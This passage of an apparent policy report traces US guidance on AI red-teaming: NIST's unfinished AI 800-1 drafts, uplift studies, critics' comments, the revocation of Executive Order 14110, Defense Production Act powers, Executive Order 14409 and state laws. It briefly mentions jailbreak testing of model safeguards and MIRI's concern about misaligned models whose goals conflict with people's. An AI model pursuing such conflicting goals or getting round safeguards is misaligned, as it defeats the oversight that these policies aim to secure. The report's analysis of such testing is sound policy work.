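The company then runs an uplift study, which compares people who have the model's help with people who don't. The participants might try to make a harmless virus that poses technical problems similar to those of a dangerous one. The company tests their skills at the start, stops the groups from sharing information, and allows several attempts, because people often improve after failing. The study also needs enough participants. Suppose five of 20 novices succeed with the model and two of 20 succeed without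 it. Even if the model made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least that large in its favour about one time in five. A study this small can't show that the model is dangerous or that it is safe.

The company red-teams the safeguards only after that. People skilled at jailbreaking try to get the same help from the version it intends to sell. If they succeed, the company might restrict the riskiest abilities to researchers at verified institutions, add monitoring, and test again. It could publish its general method and the backgrounds of its experts, but would have to be careful with detailed attack scenarios and the names of pathogens.

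The appendix also describes the cheaper option of comparing the new model with an older one that has already been studied. In the institute's example, laboratory studies have found that model A gives substantial help with making viruses, and a developer concludes that model B's risk is manageable because B does much worse on questions about laboratory problems. This inference is weak because model B could do much worse than a dangerous model and still be dangerous. The comparison would be more convincing if model A had been found harmless.

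### What the critics wanted and what changed

More than 70 experts commented on the 2024 draft, according to NIST's *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*. In response, NIST added appendices on measurement, biological and chemical misuse, and cyberattacks. It also put more emphasis on marginal risk and added advice for developers of open models and for other companies in the supply chain.

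Schuett, Williams and colleagues at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a British nonprofit, thought developers would struggle to tell whether the guidance applied to them. In *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, they estimated that at least 180 publicly released models already met the order's criteria for size and training method. Whether a model counted therefore depended on how well it performed dangerous tasks, which companies might judge differently. They suggested naming models that were likely to qualify, such as those trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The institute kept the order's definition unchanged.

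GovAI's researchers had more success with their objection to risk thresholds. In the 2024 draft, the institute told companies to decide how much risk was unacceptable for each threat profile. Schuett and colleagues didn't want release decisions to depend on comparing estimates of the probability and severity of harm with such a limit. They wanted the guidance to allow capability thresholds, which set out the protections a company needs once its model can do certain things. Capability thresholds are easier to apply because a company can test a model's abilities but has little data on how often people will attempt an attack. In the 2025 draft, the institute dropped the instruction to set risk thresholds and told developers to match expected capabilities with suitable mitigations. It did not take up the researchers' call for safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe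 enough to release. It also did not add advice on monitoring AI agents to the main text.

Some changes weakened the guidance. In 2024, the U.S. AI Safety Institute told developers to rely on outside experts who were "meaningfully independent", but the 2025 version made independence only one factor to consider when choosing a red team. The institute also dropped its advice to state how long a red team's results should remain valid, and its request for a summary of the strategies the team had tried. It had told developers to consider whether to modify, delay or cancel a risky release, but the new version no longer mentioned cancelling.

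The Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, called the 2025 draft a "marked improvement" but asked the institute to encourage developers to put independent experts on their red teams. It also wanted clearer reasons for each record developers were supposed to keep, and better protection of users' privacy during monitoring.

CDT noted that the guidance didn't help developers prevent bias or unlawful discrimination. The 2024 draft had expressly excluded both, and the 2025 draft left them out without naming them, though section 3(d) of the order names discriminatory outputs. CDT accepted the narrower scope because one document couldn't cover every risk, and because planning, testing and monitoring help with other harms too. It also referred developers to the Generative AI Profile. This defence is reasonable, but NIST still gave its most detailed instructions for only part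 of what the order called red-teaming.

MIRI's *Comments on US AISI Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024) pointed out a different omission and asked for future guidance on accidents and on misaligned models, whose own goals conflict with what people want. The 2025 draft still focused on deliberate misuse.

### No final version

Comments on the second draft closed on 15 March 2025. As of December 2026, no final version of AI 800-1 can be found. The institute, renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, has published several later documents, but the only version of AI 800-1 that NIST lists among the centre's news is the second draft. Because the guidance was unfinished, the order's interim list of four hazards presumably remained in force until Trump revoked the order, five days after the second draft came out.

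CAISI's later guidance has concentrated on other kinds of testing. On 30 January 2026 it released a draft on automated benchmarks, NIST AI 800-2, which covers choosing a benchmark, running it and reporting the results. In NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, CAISI said it expected to write voluntary guidelines for further types of evaluation. It followed the draft with reports on the statistics of benchmark results (AI 800-3) and on monitoring AI systems after release (AI 800-4). In July 2026 NAAIMES, an international network of government AI institutes to which CAISI belongs, published its own guidance on evaluations, which expressly excludes red-team testing from its scope (NAAIMES, 2026).

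On 24 November 2026, the centre, by then renamed CAISSI, asked for comments on a draft about uplift studies, which AI 800-1 had described in its biological appendix. The announcement, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), uses "SI" (super intelligence) where earlier documents used "AI", in keeping with an executive order that Trump issued in September. Comments are open until 22 February 2027. NIST's most detailed advice on red-teaming a powerful model's safeguards still appears to be the unfinished draft of January 2025.

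## What did the January 2025 revocation end, and what survived it?

In their 2024 platform, Republicans promised to repeal Joe Biden's "dangerous Executive Order that hinders AI Innovation", which they accused of imposing "Radical Leftwing ideas" on the technology. Trump revoked that order, Executive Order 14110, on 20 January 2025, the day he took office. He did so through Executive Order 14148, *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025), which revokes 78 of Biden's orders and memoranda. Executive Order 14110 is 59th on the list, and AI appears nowhere else in the text. The reasons given for the whole list concern diversity programmes, immigration, climate policy and inflation.

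Revoking an order doesn't undo what agencies have already done under it. Trump therefore told the heads of the White House's Domestic Policy Council and National Economic Council to review everything agencies had done under the revoked orders and to "rescind, replace, or amend" it as appropriate.

Three days later he signed Executive Order 14179, which deals only with AI. The text in the Federal Register (2025) revokes nothing itself and refers to Executive Order 14110 as already revoked, although its first section says that it "revokes certain existing AI policies and directives". It required Trump's advisers on science, AI and national security to review all actions taken under the old order and find any that conflicted, or might conflict, with a new policy of sustaining "America's global AI dominance". Agencies then had to suspend, revise or rescind those actions, or propose to, as far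 as the law allowed. If that took time, they had to grant whatever exemptions they could in the meantime.

Trump set no deadline for finishing this review and didn't require anyone to publish the results. If a Biden-era document is still on an agency's website, outsiders therefore can't tell whether anyone decided to keep it.

### Reasons and objections

The administration justified the change by saying that Biden's policies were barriers to innovation and that AI should be "free from ideological bias or engineered social agendas". The second reason does apply to parts of Executive Order 14110, which covered equity and civil rights at length and whose definition of red-teaming named discriminatory outputs as a flaw. But it doesn't apply to the reporting duty, because the interim list of hazards left out bias.

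The complaint about barriers is also weak for this part of the order. Even if the proposed rule had taken ten times as many hours as BIS estimated, each of 15 companies would have spent about 3,300 hours a year on reports. That is less than the work of two full-time employees, at firms that spend billions of dollars on computing.

The better argument for repeal was the legal one, that Biden had stretched the Defense Production Act to cover something Congress never had in mind. This probably didn't matter much to the administration, which has used the Act freely itself. Roll Call's *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects* (2026) reports $42 million for a gas pipeline from Pennsylvania to New York and up to $425 million for upgrading coal-fired power plants.

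One argument against repeal is that the government gave up its only general requirement that frontier developers report their safety tests, and didn't replace it for more than 16 months. Companies also lost some predictability. In June 2026, Axios' *Trump's shadow AI policy* described an administration that had rescinded Biden's requirements and then intervened case by case without clear rules. PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026) reported that some in the industry were "yearning for a return to Biden-style regulation". The point about predictability relies on hindsight, though, and keeping the reporting requirement wouldn't have stopped a president from intervening in other ways.

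### What lost its force

The revocation immediately ended the legal effect of section 3(d), because that section defined AI red-teaming only "for purposes of this order". Agencies may still use its wording, but the revoked Executive Order 14110 does not require them to.

The Commerce Secretary's obligation to collect reports ended at the same time. BIS did not return the answers companies had already sent, and it could still ask for more, because that power came from Congress. It runs its ordinary industry surveys under the same section of the DPA and a 2012 executive order, which Trump did not revoke. It could probably send AI developers a new questionnaire without a new presidential order.

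The proposed rule was only a draft, so nobody had to cancel it. As of December 2026, BIS appears to have published neither a final version nor a notice of withdrawal under the rule's identifier, RIN 0694-AJ55. The rule is effectively dead because BIS wrote it to carry out section 4.2 of the now-revoked order. To revive it, BIS would have to give it a new justification and almost certainly take new comments.

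Trump treated the White House budget office's memos differently because they bound agencies. M-24-10 covered how agencies use AI, and M-24-18 covered how they buy it. Both drew on Acts of Congress as well as Biden's order, so revoking the order didn't automatically end them. Executive Order 14179 gave the budget office 60 days to revise them, and in April 2025 the office issued replacements, M-25-21 and M-25-22. Under M-25-21, agencies must still test "high-impact" AI before they use it. The requirement is for testing in general, so an agency can meet it without deciding whether its test counts as red-teaming.

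Biden's order had amended a 2015 order that declared a national emergency over malicious hacking. When the White House reported the revocation to the Speaker of the House on 17 March 2025, it said the emergency itself "remains in effect".

### Where the wording lives on

The definition survives most intact in NIST's online glossary. The entry for *artificial intelligence red-teaming* consists of the first sentence of section 3(d), from "a structured testing effort" to "in collaboration with developers of AI". It cites SP 800-218A, NIST's guide to secure AI development, as its source and doesn't indicate that the wording came from the Biden order that Trump revoked.

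The glossary omits the order's second sentence, which mentioned adversarial methods and gave the examples of flaws. The surviving definition is therefore even broader than the original, since it doesn't require an adversary. It also no longer names discriminatory outputs. This looks like an editing accident, since the source dates from Biden's presidency, but it suits the new administration's policy. The same glossary still has the older security entry for *red team*, which requires the group to emulate an attacker, so a company can do AI red-teaming as NIST defines it without having what NIST defines as a red team.

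That matters because at least one state legislature relied on NIST for the meaning of the term. Colorado's AI law of 2024, as first passed, offered a defence to a company that found and fixed a violation through "adversarial testing or red teaming, as those terms are defined or used by" NIST. A company that had found bias in a hiring tool by comparing matched applications could have cited the AI entry, under which almost any structured search for flaws qualifies. The state's attorney general could have cited the security entry in response. The phrase "defined or used" makes it harder to choose between them, because NIST AI 800-1 defines the term broadly but uses it narrowly.

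Texas's 2025 Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act protects a company that discovers a violation through "testing, including adversarial testing or red-team testing". Because any testing qualifies, it hardly matters whether a particular test counts as red-teaming. The law also gives credit to companies that follow the Generative AI Profile, which NIST wrote under Biden's order. Trump ordered his advisers to review that guidance, but it now has legal consequences in Texas that it never had at the federal level.

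Companies also kept the definition. OpenAI used the order's wording in its paper on external red-teaming, published around the change of administration. The revocation could hardly affect that use, since companies can define their own work as they like.

### The power to ask, renewed ten weeks at a time

Most of the DPA expires unless Congress renews it. The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) lists four provisions that don't expire, and the power to demand information isn't one of them. If that power lapses, BIS loses the legal basis for new compulsory surveys.

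The power has already lapsed once since the revocation, in October and November 2025. After a short extension to 30 January 2026, Congress used the annual defence act to move the expiry date to September, according to the budget watchdog Taxpayers for Common Sense. A stopgap spending act then moved it from 30 September to 11 December 2026 (Congressional Record, 2026). That act became law on 2 September, as GovCon Wire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts* reported. No further extension appears to have followed by 5 December, which leaves the power six days to run. Congress has renewed parts of the Act at least 53 times since 1950, so a permanent lapse seems unlikely.

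A longer renewal, the DPA Modernization Act, is pending in the House. Formally titled *To modernize and reauthorize the Defense Production Act of 1950* (2026), it would extend the law to 30 September 2031. The House Committee on Financial Services approved it 41–0 in April. In June, an amendment to attach the measure to the annual defence bill was submitted to the House Rules Committee (2026). By mid-August, nobody had introduced a matching bill in the Senate.

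The bill would make only minor changes to the power to gather information. According to the Congressional Research Service, it would raise the maximum fine from $10,000 to $100,000, both for refusing to answer and for breaching the confidentiality of the answers. It would also bar the president from using the power to obtain sensitive personal data. A $100,000 fine would still be trivial for a leading AI company, whose executives would presumably worry more about the year in prison that current law allows.

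Two other changes in the bill could matter more for AI. It would add public health emergencies to the Act's definition of national defence, which would make it easier to justify asking whether a model helps people make biological weapons. It would also set up a subcommittee on emerging technology, including AI. The Congressional Research Service does not mention any requirement that AI developers report their tests, so a president who wanted one would still have to impose it, as Biden did.

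### What does the old duty's work now

Trump returned to the testing of unreleased models on 2 June 2026, with Executive Order 14409. He had pulled an earlier version amid concerns that it could make American AI less competitive, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers*. The final order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave officials 60 days to set up two things.

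One is a classified set of benchmarks for measuring how good AI models are at hacking. The director of the National Security Agency uses the results to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". The other is a voluntary framework for developers. A company can ask whether a model it is still developing is covered. If it is, the company can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", and help officials choose those partners. Under the order, the 30 days are counted from the release to partners, although Morrison Foerster summarises them as 30 days before deployment. Because the partners are supposed to get early access, officials could see a model more than a month before the public does.

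| | Executive Order 14110 | Executive Order 14409 |
|---|---|---|
| Which models | above a published amount of training compute | above a classified threshold of hacking ability |
| What the government gets | written reports, including results of the company's own red-team tests | access to the model |
| When | on an ongoing basis, starting with plans to train | up to 30 days before release to trusted partners |
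| Is it compulsory? | yes | no |
| Does it define AI red-teaming? | yes | no, and the term does not appear |

In some ways the new scheme is better designed than the old reporting duty. Under the old duty, officials could only read about tests the company had chosen, and the definition of red-teaming was loose enough to cover most of them. With access to the model, officials can run their own tests. Because companies can ask about unfinished models, the new scheme also does not need to use training compute as a proxy for ability. But it is much narrower. It concerns hacking, so it would not cover a model that was dangerous only because of the information it could give about pathogens. It also gives officials no information about training plans or the security of model weights.

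The framework is voluntary on paper, but whether it is really voluntary is disputed. Under Section 3(c), nothing in that part of the order authorises mandatory licensing or "preclearance" of AI models. But ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Conner (2026) argues in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI* (Lawfare) that the result is licensing in practice.

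Critics on the right and the left agree that the framework is in effect a mandatory licensing system. On the right, the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) called it "a de facto involuntary licensing/preapproval regime" in June. On the left, the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls it "voluntary" in name only.

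The evidence suggests that companies are under real pressure to volunteer, but that the pressure does not come from Executive Order 14409. Both interventions came before the framework was ready, which was reportedly in early August, and the one against Anthropic relied on export controls, not on the order. They show that the government can hold up a model by other means, and a company that knows this has a strong reason to volunteer. The administration has not published the framework, so it is harder to judge how much companies must hand over. Conner points out that even which models it covers remains unclear. Outsiders also cannot tell whether it defines red-teaming or asks for the results of companies' own tests.

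California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect on 1 January 2026, may now be the closest thing to the old duty. It uses the same threshold of 10²⁶ operations as Biden's order. The largest developers must publish how they assess catastrophic risks and regularly send the state's emergency services office summaries of their assessments of the risks from internal use of their models. But the statute uses the term "assessments" and doesn't define red-teaming.

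Some members of Congress want to go further than Biden did. *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), from the AI news site Transformer, describes three major proposals as of 4 December, none of which has become law. Each would create a regulator inside the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act is milder and would set no binding federal safety standards.
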